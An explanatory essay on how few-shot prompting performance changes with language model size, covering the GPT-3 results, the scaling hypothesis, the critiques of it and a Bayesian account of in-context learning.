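# How few-shot performance and output diversity change with language model size

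## Few-shot prompting, model size and the meaning of generalisation

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Few-shot prompting gets such a model to do a task by placing a few worked examples before the question. The model isn't retrained, but reads the examples as ordinary text and continues from them. Larger models usually do this better than smaller ones, and researchers disagree about why. Some think larger models are better at learning from the examples, while others think they took in more during training and the examples help bring it out. The disagreement is hard to follow without a rough idea of how these models work, and "learning" and "generalisation" each have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

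### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "She poured a cup of", a model might give 0.6 to "tea", 0.3 to "coffee", 0.1 to "milk" and close to zero to nearly all of the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

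A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next. "Model size" usually means the number of parameters, written as 125M for 125 million or 175B for 175 billion.

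The usual score for prediction is the loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. In the example, the loss is 0.51 nats if the next word was "tea" and 2.30 if it was "milk". Researchers average the loss over many tokens. The average never reaches zero on real text, because most sentences could have continued in more than one way.

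A model that has had only this training is a base model. Most models the public uses have also had post-training, which is later training on instructions, human preferences or rewards.

Picking the next token at random, according to the probabilities, is called sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the picking is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

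$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the tea, coffee and milk probabilities stay as they were. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of picking "tea" approaches 1. The same model, with the same parameters, can therefore look repetitive or erratic depending on the temperature the experimenter sets, so comparing how varied two models' outputs are means little unless the temperature is known.

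### A prompt with a rule in it

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give this example of a few-shot prompt:

> 1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

The answer is 12. To produce it, a model has to infer that the semicolons separate items, that each item is a sum with a result, and that the result is always one too high, since 1 + 3 is 4 and 7 + 12 is 19. Then it has to add 8 and 3 and add one more.

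Two examples are not enough to determine the rule. "Four times the first number, minus the second, plus four" also gives 5 and 20, but it would make the last answer 33. A model that answers 12 is in effect using the simpler rule. The prompt doesn't favour either rule, so that preference must come from the model's training or design.

The model also has to choose 12 over 11, which Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out is almost certainly the most likely token after "8 + 3" in ordinary text. They use the example to argue against the "stochastic parrot" view, on which language models merely emit the most likely next word. It does count against a crude version of that view. But the model is still predicting the next token, and the two unusual sums in the prompt have made 12 more probable than 11. How two examples can shift the probabilities that far still needs to be explained.

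Real models can do this task when given enough examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six models of 7B to 14B parameters on 100 such problems, with numbers up to 999. The right answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so a model could not succeed by copying. All six models got some problems right, and accuracy rose with the number of examples. The two best, Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 (14B), were nearly perfect with eight examples. In a version with numbers from 0 to 9, Gemma-2 (9B) was right 33% of the time with four examples and 86% of the time with sixteen. The experiment does not isolate the effect of size, because the models came from different developers and years.

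The standard terms for these set-ups come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction or question but no worked examples. A one-shot prompt includes one example, and a few-shot prompt includes several. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the model's input, but many later experiments use only a handful. The model's parameters stay fixed in all of these settings, unlike in fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on a dataset for the task, typically thousands of labelled examples or more.

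Brown and colleagues note that zero-shot prompting can be unfairly hard. A request for a table of world records in the 200 metres does not specify what the table should look like, and even a person might get it wrong. An example can therefore help without teaching anything about the task itself. Stanford AI Lab lists four things that a model can learn from examples: the kind of inputs, the possible outputs, how inputs map to outputs, and the format. If the examples are sentences of financial news labelled "Positive" or "Negative", a model trained on many sentiment judgements may only need to identify the task as sentiment classification.

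In-context learning is any improvement in a model's predictions that comes from material in the prompt. The term covers both task recognition, in which the examples identify a task the model already encountered in training, and task learning, in which the model learns from the examples an input-to-output rule that training did not supply. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns anything new.

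### What it means for larger models to do better

Write $A(N,k)$ for the accuracy of a model with $N$ parameters when the prompt has $k$ examples. The few-shot gain is how much the examples add, for the same model and the same task:

$$G(N,k) = A(N,k) - A(N,0)$$

"Larger models are better at few-shot tasks" can then mean that $A$ rises with $N$, so larger models get more answers right. It can also mean that $G$ rises with $N$, so larger models benefit more from having examples at all. Or it can mean that accuracy climbs faster with $k$ when $N$ is larger, so each further example helps a larger model more. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false. The table below uses invented numbers to show three ways (P, Q and R) that a larger model could compare with the same small one.

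| Accuracy (%) | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 8 | Gain at k = 8 | Rise from k = 1 to k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Large model P | 50 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Large model Q | 25 | 65 | 75 | 50 | 10 |
| Large model R | 50 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Model P scores higher than the small model at every number of examples, but gains exactly as much from them. Model Q gains much more, but most of its gain comes from the first example, which may only have shown the format. After that, Q improves more slowly than the small model. Model R improves the most from examples two to eight, but its overall gain is no larger than the small model's because the first example lowered its score.

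The formula also limits how much a model can gain if it does well without examples. A model that scores 90% with no examples cannot gain more than 10 points, however well it uses them. In the modified addition task, nothing in the prompt "8 + 3 =" indicates that an extra one should be added, so $A(N,0)$ should be close to zero and the gain should nearly equal the accuracy with examples. Whether $G$ can rise with size therefore depends a good deal on which task the experimenter picked.

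### Generalisation

Claims that larger models "generalise better" have a similar problem. In the most modest sense, a model generalises if it succeeds on new inputs for a familiar task. For example, it might correctly add 4,817 and 2,396 without having seen that sum in training, or correctly label the sentiment of a review written yesterday.

A model can also generalise to a new rule that only the examples show, as in the modified addition. It would not apply this rule without them.

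In the most demanding sense, generalisation means solving a new kind of problem when neither the training data nor the prompt contains the method. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a linguist who has to work out the parts of speech of a language new to her. She knows what nouns and verbs are like in other languages, but she has to decide how that knowledge applies to this one.

Ye and colleagues use "task-level generalisation" to mean the ability to perform novel tasks when the model is in use. This covers both new rules and new kinds of problem, which are very different. A model that can already add only has to find the "plus one", so its success is weak evidence that it could do what the linguist does.

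Outsiders mostly do not know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot tell which of these senses applies to a real task. Ye and colleagues say only that their off-by-one sums are likely unseen or very rare in training text. The uncertainty is greater for the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top bracket on the form, and describes most of the sources only in general terms. With that much text, a rule that looks new to the experimenter may already be in the training data. The data may also include test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination.

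### Valid, diverse and novel outputs

Accuracy works as a measure when there is one right answer. Writing a story, a program or a new test question has many acceptable outputs, so researchers ask other questions about them. Suppose a prompt contains "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20;" and the task is to write one more item that follows the same rule. An experimenter samples six outputs, of which three are "8 + 3 = 12", two are "7 + 12 = 20" and one is "5 + 5 = 10".

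Validity is whether an output meets the requirements. Five of the six outputs are valid, and "5 + 5 = 10" is invalid because the rule makes the answer 11. Diversity is how much the outputs differ from each other. The six include three distinct outputs, but counting distinct outputs is a crude measure because it would treat "8 + 3 = 12" and "8 + 4 = 13" as fully different. Novelty is how much an output differs from some reference set. If the reference set is the examples in the prompt, four of the six outputs are new and the other two are copies.

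A high score on one of these measures can hide a low score on another. The wrong sum, "8 + 3 = 12", raises both diversity and novelty here, and a model that produced random digits would score very well on both. Only one distinct output in the batch, "5 + 5 = 10", is both valid and new. Novelty also depends on the reference set, since this sum is new relative to the prompt but surely not to the training data.

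### Why the evidence comes mostly from open models

Testing any claim about size requires knowing $N$, which the companies with the strongest models seldom publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. The largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the report suggests that the missing figures hide further growth. Its data run to February 2026, and there is little sign of change since. In December 2026, Our World in Data found that about half of the 1,102 "notable" models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI had no figure for the computation used in training. Many of those were the newest leading models. Computation differs from parameter count, but it is easier to estimate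 from outside.

Developers do sometimes disclose a model's size. In June 2026, xAI put its new Grok V9-Medium at 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026), even though the company had recently shared last place in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), with 14 points to IBM's 95. But a single model's parameter count is of limited use, because models from different developers differ in much more than size. For example, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32B model, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its data was prepared more carefully.

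Researchers want a model family, meaning models of several sizes that one developer built with largely the same data and method. Families with downloadable weights work best because anyone can run every size on the same prompts at the same temperature. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, each available as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions.

Even then $N$ can be ambiguous. One of the five, the 26B A4B, is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for any one prediction. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that it has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion for each token. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scores 82.6, against 85.2 for the 31B model, which uses all its parameters every time. The two models are close in size by total parameters, but the 31B model is about eight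 times as large by active parameters, so a graph of accuracy against size will look quite different depending on which count it uses.

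## The view that larger models learn better from examples

On this view, larger models know more than smaller ones and are also better at working out a task from the examples in the prompt. The best-known evidence comes from the GPT-3 paper (Brown et al., May 2020).

At the time, getting good results on a language task usually meant fine-tuning a model for it. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could attempt some tasks from the prompt alone but did them badly, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues had reason to expect that size would help, because researchers had already found that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Doing a task from a prompt depends on the many skills a model has absorbed into its parameters, so it seemed plausible that this ability would also improve with size.

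### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, with 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 175B parameters. The largest, GPT-3, is 1,400 times the size of the smallest. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web, so the eight form a model family. Larger models use more computation on each token, so computation increased with size.

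Up to 13B, each model is about two or three times as large as the one before it, but the 175B model is more than thirteen times as large as the 13B one. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly at 175B, perhaps partly because no models between those two sizes were tested.

To test a model, the researchers drew examples at random from a task's training set and put them before the question. Every model could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, which limited how many examples would fit. More examples usually helped, but because this wasn't always true, on some tasks they tried several numbers of examples on a separate set of questions and used the number that worked best.

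Brown and colleagues explain the ability as a by-product of predicting text. Some passages repeat a small task several times, such as a page of sums or a list of misspelt words with their corrections. A model can better predict the tenth line of such a list if it has worked out what the first nine have in common. Training on a huge amount of text might therefore produce a general ability to pick up a pattern partway through a passage. Brown and colleagues call this "meta-learning", or learning to learn. Training is the slow "outer loop", which changes the weights, and in-context learning is the fast "inner loop", which happens while the model reads a single prompt.

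### The two central graphs

The first graph plots accuracy against the number of examples for one task, removing symbols inserted into a word. Given "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", the model has to answer "succession". The lines for larger models climb more steeply. With 100 examples, the eight models scored 0.1%, 0.3%, 2.2%, 4.2%, 6.6%, 11.0%, 27.3% and 67.2%, from smallest to largest.

Much of the largest model's lead comes from the first example. GPT-3 scored 8.3% with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with 100. The 13B model scored 6.6% with one example and 27.3% with 100. Between one example and 100, the two models improved by almost the same amount, about 22 and 21 points. This counts slightly against the view that larger models learn better from examples, because a single example may only clarify what the task is.

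The second graph shows average accuracy across all 42 benchmarks that the researchers scored by accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster, so larger models gain more from examples. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are "more proficient at in-context learning", but they warn that the graph is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". An average over such different tests is hard to interpret because a gain of ten points doesn't mean the same thing on a true-or-false test, where guessing gets half the answers right, as on an arithmetic test, where it gets almost none.

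### Results on particular tasks

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. Its score with 64 examples beat the best fine-tuned models that also worked from memory. But examples of other trivia questions can't supply the answer to a new one, so the knowledge must have come from training. Brown and colleagues suggest that accuracy on TriviaQA grows with model size because larger models absorb more facts.

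On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% without examples to 41.5% with them. Brown and colleagues think that the questions, or the style of their answers, may have been unlike GPT-3's training data, and that the examples helped it adapt.

In arithmetic, GPT-3 given 50 examples got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. It solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The 13B model solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than 10% of every other kind of problem. GPT-3 was probably not recalling memorised answers, since a search of its training data found few of the test problems and its mistakes included forgetting to carry a one.

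Brown and colleagues designed five more tasks to test whether a model could learn something unfamiliar. In each task, the model has to recover a common English word from a distorted version.

| Task | Example | GPT-3, no examples (%) | GPT-3, one example (%) | GPT-3, 100 examples (%) | 13B model, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 27.3 |
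| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 | 27.7 |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 | 25.6 |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the first four tasks, GPT-3 did poorly without examples, much better with one, and better still with 100. Models of every size failed at word reversal. This is odd if the models were simply learning rules from examples, because reversal is about the easiest of the five rules to state, and a person would need only one or two examples to learn it.

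The explanation may be how the models read text. They see tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word each, so they don't receive a common word as separate letters. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, thinks this explains much of the weakness on the anagram tasks and also made GPT-3 look worse at arithmetic than it was. Just writing the numbers with commas improved its five-digit addition. If Gwern is right, the failure on reversed words reflects tokenization more than the models' ability to learn.

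The last of these unusual tests was a set of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical question asks which of five word pairs has the same relationship as "audacious" and "boldness". Guessing would get 20%, and the average college applicant got 57%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with 20. In the seven smaller models, examples raised the score by at most 2.7 points and sometimes lowered it.

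The few-shot gain did not always grow with size, however. The table compares the two largest models on five of the tasks.

| Task | 13B: none → few-shot (%) | Gain | 175B: none → few-shot (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 52.7 → 53.5 | 0.8 | 53.7 → 65.2 | 11.5 |
| Rotated letters | 2.6 → 27.7 | 25.1 | 3.7 → 37.9 | 34.2 |
| WebQuestions | 8.2 → 33.5 | 25.3 | 14.4 → 41.5 | 27.1 |
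| TriviaQA | 41.8 → 57.5 | 15.7 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 6.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 15.4 → 55.5 | 40.1 | 76.9 → 100.0 | 23.1 |

On TriviaQA and addition, the larger model did so well without examples that adding them helped it less than it helped the smaller model. These two results don't refute the view, but they show that larger models have at most a tendency to gain more from examples.

Examples could also hurt a model that was too small to use them. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues rewrote it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with examples to show that the answer should be exactly one word. The new format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10 points. With only one example, every model did worse than with none, perhaps because it takes several to make the pattern clear.

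On some tasks, size and examples together helped very little. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4% at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would get 50%. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models were at chance and GPT-3 was only slightly above it on most of the test. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models are generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, which might be because they process text in only one direction.

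### The argument for meta-learning

High scores alone would not show that GPT-3 learned anything from its prompts. The argument that it did rests mainly on the scrambled words, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The word puzzles are artificial, so they are unlikely to appear in the training data.
2. GPT-3 can rarely solve them from an instruction alone, so it did not arrive with the ability ready to use.
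3. It solves many of them once it has examples, so it must have got what it was missing from the examples.
4. Larger models do this better, so the ability to learn from examples grows with size.

Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they say they cannot be certain the puzzles were absent from the training data.

That first step is the weakest, and the others lean on it heavily. Steps 2 and 3 describe a pattern in the scores, with failure before the examples and success after them, but the same pattern turns up where nobody would say that the model had learned the task from its prompt. The 13B model got 15.4% of two-digit additions right with only an instruction and 73.0% with a single worked sum. One sum cannot teach a model to add. The ability must have been there already, and the example somehow made the model use it. (With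 50 worked sums the same model fell back to 55.5%, which is also hard to square with the idea that it was learning addition from them.)

So we can't tell from the scores whether the word puzzles are a different case. We would need to know that the training data contained nothing like them, which is hard to establish for a large part of the web. People do write words with dots or spaces between the letters, for emphasis or to get past a filter. The researchers' search for overlaps ignored punctuation, so it was no help with symbol removal. Even if the puzzles were new, the model had certainly learned English spelling in training, and it may have learned quite little from the examples.

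Step 4 also has a gap. If larger models are better at removing symbols after seeing examples, they may be better at learning from the examples, or they may already know more about spelling and need only a hint. We would expect the size trend in either case.

Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum, from recognising a task the model met in exactly the same form in training to learning a skill entirely from scratch. They expect different tasks to fall at different points on it. They say the ability to translate must come from training, since no prompt could teach a language. They think tasks involving scrambled or made-up words are the most likely to be learned from scratch.

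Later experiments aim to use tasks that models are less likely to have seen before. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by swapping addition and multiplication, and asks models to work out the change from examples. Scores started at around 20% with no examples, partly because some answers stay the same (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4). GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, did not learn from the examples.

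This is better evidence than the scrambled words that some models can follow a rule that contradicts their training. It is weaker evidence about size, because the GPT-5 models come from a different developer and write out their reasoning before they answer, which may explain the difference. Working out a rule from examples was also much harder than following a stated one. Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7% when the prompt explained the changed rule and gave no examples, and *MatheMagic* reports an advantage of more than 30 points for a stated rule over 512 examples.

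*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) compares Qwen3 models of different sizes on tasks where a hidden rule turns one string of 0s and 1s into another. With 128 examples, accuracy rose with parameter count, to nearly 35% for the 14B model. All the models did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer in the prompt, so they were making some use of the input.

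The same trend appeared in Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA instead of human writing. With many examples, Evo2 did better than Qwen3 models of similar size. Since the Evo2 models had seen no written puzzles, it is less likely that the examples merely prompted them to recall familiar exercises. But genomes contain patterns such as repeated and reversed sequences, so some of the rules may still have been familiar in another form. Even if larger models do learn new rules from examples, a score of 35% means they still got about two-thirds of the answers on this test wrong.

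None of these results establishes how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from recognition. Experiments that deliberately mislabel the examples test this more directly.

### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 can learn from examples, although nobody designed it to. OpenAI took a fairly old design, made it far larger and trained it on a great deal of text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues from this result that many other abilities will arrive in the same way. The "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that keeps working as it grows, they can keep training larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many varied tasks.

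He begins his explanation by saying that neural networks "are lazy". Memorising is easier than learning a general method, and it works well enough when there is little data. For example, a network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it needs for a general method of adding, so storing sums is more efficient at first. But the web contains far too many sums to store. With enough text, and a network large enough to represent the general method, training eventually favours that method.

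Gwern thinks that learning from examples arises in the same way, but at a higher level. Text contains a huge number of slightly different small tasks. Learning each one separately becomes impractical, and a general method for working out the current task predicts the text better. A small model, or one trained on too little text, never reaches this point. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Gwern adds that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts first, because facts often improve its predictions, while the ability to learn from a prompt helps only occasionally.

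The benefit of such abilities can look tiny when averaged over a whole text. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't tell whether to write "he" or "she" gives each a probability of one half, which adds 0.69 nats to its loss compared with a model that is sure of the right answer. Spread over the 73 characters of the sentence, that is less than 0.01 nats per character, even though a person would notice the wrong pronoun immediately. Gwern argues that the last small improvements in loss matter most, because they come from things like logic and common sense, which the model must learn to improve further.

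Gwern's explanation of why few-shot learning should improve with size is plausible, but the GPT-3 experiments don't test it directly, because they measured what the models could do, not what training does inside them. He also suggests that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, may have been too small for meta-learning. But Brown and colleagues' 1.3B model went from 0% to 14.5% on rotated letters when given 100 examples, so on that task at least, the ability grew gradually.

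Gwern was also doubtful at first, and admits that the argument from prediction to intelligence long seemed to him "too much like a magic trick". A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand a great deal, but that didn't mean any real model would get close. He thought there might not be enough text in the world, or that models might keep learning facts without learning anything deeper. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss kept falling along the predicted curve and new abilities appeared as it fell.

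In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls by a predictable amount as computation increases, from a strong one, that unexpected abilities emerge as it does. The weak hypothesis can fail a test. Their main objection is that the strong one can't, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when, so the failure of any particular ability to appear wouldn't count against it. This objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that few-shot accuracy rises with size within a model family, which anyone with a set of models can check.

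Gwern returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. He writes that "the curves have not bent" and that new abilities have kept appearing. But he also predicts that parameter counts will stop rising, because research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model had implied that the largest models were undertrained, meaning they had seen too little text for their size. He expects Google's PaLM to be the peak in parameter count for models that use all their parameters on every token, with later gains coming from more training.

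He has since added notes on how the predictions turned out. He says his most important mistake was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, which ChatGPT's release proved wrong. He had also expected the largest vision models to become resistant to images designed to fool them. In a 2025 note he calls this "not yet proven", which he attributes partly to researchers having shifted their attention to small models.

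The change of mind about parameters affects how we read the GPT-3 results, because that experiment compared models with different numbers of parameters trained on the same amount of text. In the scaling hypothesis, scaling up can mean adding parameters, text or computation, so a model can be scaled up without getting bigger. Evidence that scaling works therefore doesn't necessarily show that adding parameters helps.

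Dario Amodei, one of the GPT-3 paper's authors and now the head of Anthropic, holds a similar position. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he still believes, as he wrote in 2017, that only about seven things matter much in building these systems. His list includes computation, the amount and breadth of the data, and training length, but it doesn't include model size as a separate item.

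Amodei says that today's models are "very good at learning and adapting" within a long prompt, and he places this somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. He concedes it is puzzling that the models first need trillions of tokens of training, far more than any person reads. He also recalls giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, although he says "it's never seen that exact thing before". This leaves the same doubt as with the scrambled words, because the model could have seen many similar lists.

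## The view that scale sharpens abilities the model already has

On the rival view, models acquire their abilities in training, and the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly indicate which one to use. For instance, a model trained on thousands of price lists may use a new one only to identify what kind of text it is continuing. On this view, larger models do better because their abilities are more reliable and because they identify more quickly which one the prompt calls for.

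Brown and colleagues' spectrum allows for this view, since at one end GPT-3 "simply recognizes and identifies tasks that it has learned during training". They thought even pure recognition would be an advance, since the model would have to organise a huge variety of demonstrations during training and find the right one later. They also remarked that "it is not even clear what humans learn from scratch".

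### Early criticism of the GPT-3 results

In *GPT-3*, written just after the GPT-3 paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the paper disappointing, mainly because of its few-shot experiments. The paper has many graphs of performance against model size, but he found only two of performance against the number of examples. One is for removing inserted symbols. The other is for SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, where the score rises with the first example and then stays nearly flat. If GPT-3 were learning these tasks as it read, he would expect later examples to keep helping.

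He thought arithmetic was an especially poor test. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty worked sums, and nostalgebraist questioned what it could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. A model that can already add needs very little help to recognize that addition is wanted, so the remaining examples could only rule out strange alternatives, such as an operation that matches addition 98% of the time. If the model was instead working out from the examples what "+" means, it would have a remarkable general ability to handle invented formal systems, but ordinary sums can't show whether it does.

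GPT-3's ability to use made-up words did impress him. The researchers defined the verb "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 used it in a sensible sentence about a little sister playing tag. They reported six successes in six such attempts, but they didn't measure how the ability changed with model size.

In the comments under the post, he added that the average across the benchmarks hides wide variation. On many tests, accuracy had nearly levelled off by 175B, well short of fine-tuned models. He cited ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and at least five of the six reading comprehension tests. On other tests, such as the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the results were so noisy that the benefit of size could have been large or close to zero. The trend looked more promising for translation, sentence completion and the artificial word puzzles. Loss,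 by contrast, fell smoothly up to 175B.

One commenter read the same graphs differently and listed eight tasks on which accuracy seemed to rise sharply only at larger model sizes. BoolQ accuracy looked flat from about 2.6B to 13B and then jumped at 175B, while arithmetic accuracy barely moved until 6.7B and then improved rapidly. A flat curve might mean only that the models were still too small. nostalgebraist looked again and thought most of the jumps were noise, although he accepted that arithmetic ability had appeared only in the larger models. The disagreement can't be settled from these graphs because they include no model between 13B and 175B.

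GPT-3 had scored at chance on the word-meaning test, but another commenter pointed out that someone had closed half the gap to fine-tuned models just by rewording the prompt. That counts against treating a flat curve as a limit of the model, and it supports the idea that GPT-3 had an ability the original prompt failed to bring out.

In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, particularly the complaint that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people. He withdrew his claim that the paper was about the least interesting one possible on its subject, because it is useful to know what happens after such a large increase in size, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". He still believed that large models are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted he had been too confident about it. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting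 in practice, and OpenAI's release of GPT-3 as a commercial service surprised him.

### Guessing the task and doing it

He developed the argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that he published under the name "nost". Its central claim is that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already show, making them more dependable and easier to use, but adds no fundamentally new ones.

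A few-shot score depends both on whether the model works out what the prompt is asking for and on whether it can do that task. Larger models tend to improve at both, and nost thinks people wrongly credit the whole improvement to the second. Roughly,

$$A(N,k) \approx P(N,k) \times S(N)$$

where $P$ is the probability that a model with $N$ parameters identifies the task from $k$ examples, and $S$ is its success rate once it has. On the sharpening view, more examples raise $P$ and leave $S$ alone. If models really learn the task from the prompt, $S$ should rise with $k$ too.

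Translation seems to fit the first pattern. The essay describes experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, on GPT-3's poor French-to-English scores without examples. In many of the failures, the model produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. When it did translate, the quality seemed about the same with or without examples. So the examples seem mainly to have made the task clear to a model that could already translate French.

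The scoring method can also make an ability look newer than it is. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100M parameters answered "George Washington" whichever US president the prompt asked for, while 3B models got the order right. nost instead gave the models a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at the probabilities for each next name. The smaller models often ranked the right name among their ten most likely guesses, so they had learned something about the order, though not enough to put the right name first.

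He also offers a reason to expect gradual improvement. Because loss is the negative log of a probability, raising the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore rewards a model heavily for getting slightly better at whatever it does worst. A small model should end up passable at almost everything, and a larger one somewhat better at all of it.

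Gwern starts from the same loss and expects some abilities to come late, because the text that requires them is rare and barely affects the average loss. The formula is compatible with both views, and which is right depends on how often an ability is useful and how much of the network it takes up. In November 2021, nost added a correction that somewhat favours Gwern's view. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large and varied set of tests, included two tasks on which performance jumped at around 100B parameters.

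### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalised the idea that a model recognises the task. They assume that each training document follows a hidden "concept", which includes things like its topic, its format and how its parts relate. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones.

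The same habit would let it handle a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". The examples point to the concept of names followed by nationalities, and the model supplies "Polish" from what it learned in training. If $c$ stands for a possible concept, the prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

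$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

As the examples accumulate, more of the weight should move to the right concept. Bayes' rule says how quickly. Suppose a task is rare in the training data, so that before seeing any examples the odds that the prompt is about this task are 1 to 99. Each example then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio $r$, which is how much more probable the example is if this is the task than if it isn't:

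$$\text{odds after } k \text{ examples} = \frac{1}{99} \times r^k$$

A small model may capture only roughly what such text looks like. If it gives an example a probability of 0.3 under the right task and 0.1 otherwise, then $r = 3$. A larger model that captures this more precisely might give 0.6 and 0.06, so $r = 10$.

| Examples | Probability of the right task, r = 3 (%) | Probability of the right task, r = 10 (%) |
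|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 |
| 3 | 21 | 91 |
| 5 | 71 | 99.9 |

Suppose that both models get 80% of the answers right once they identify the task. Without examples, both score about 1%. With three examples, the small model scores 17% and the large one 73%, and with five they score 57% and 80%. The large model has a steeper curve and a bigger few-shot gain, although neither model has learned anything new about the task. So the steeper curves in the GPT-3 paper alone cannot show that larger models are better at learning new tasks.

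The large model here arguably learns more from each example, but only about which familiar task it has been given. If training left a task with zero probability, its odds start at zero and stay there when multiplied by ten. Experimenters can test this difference between the two views, at least when they know what was in the training data.

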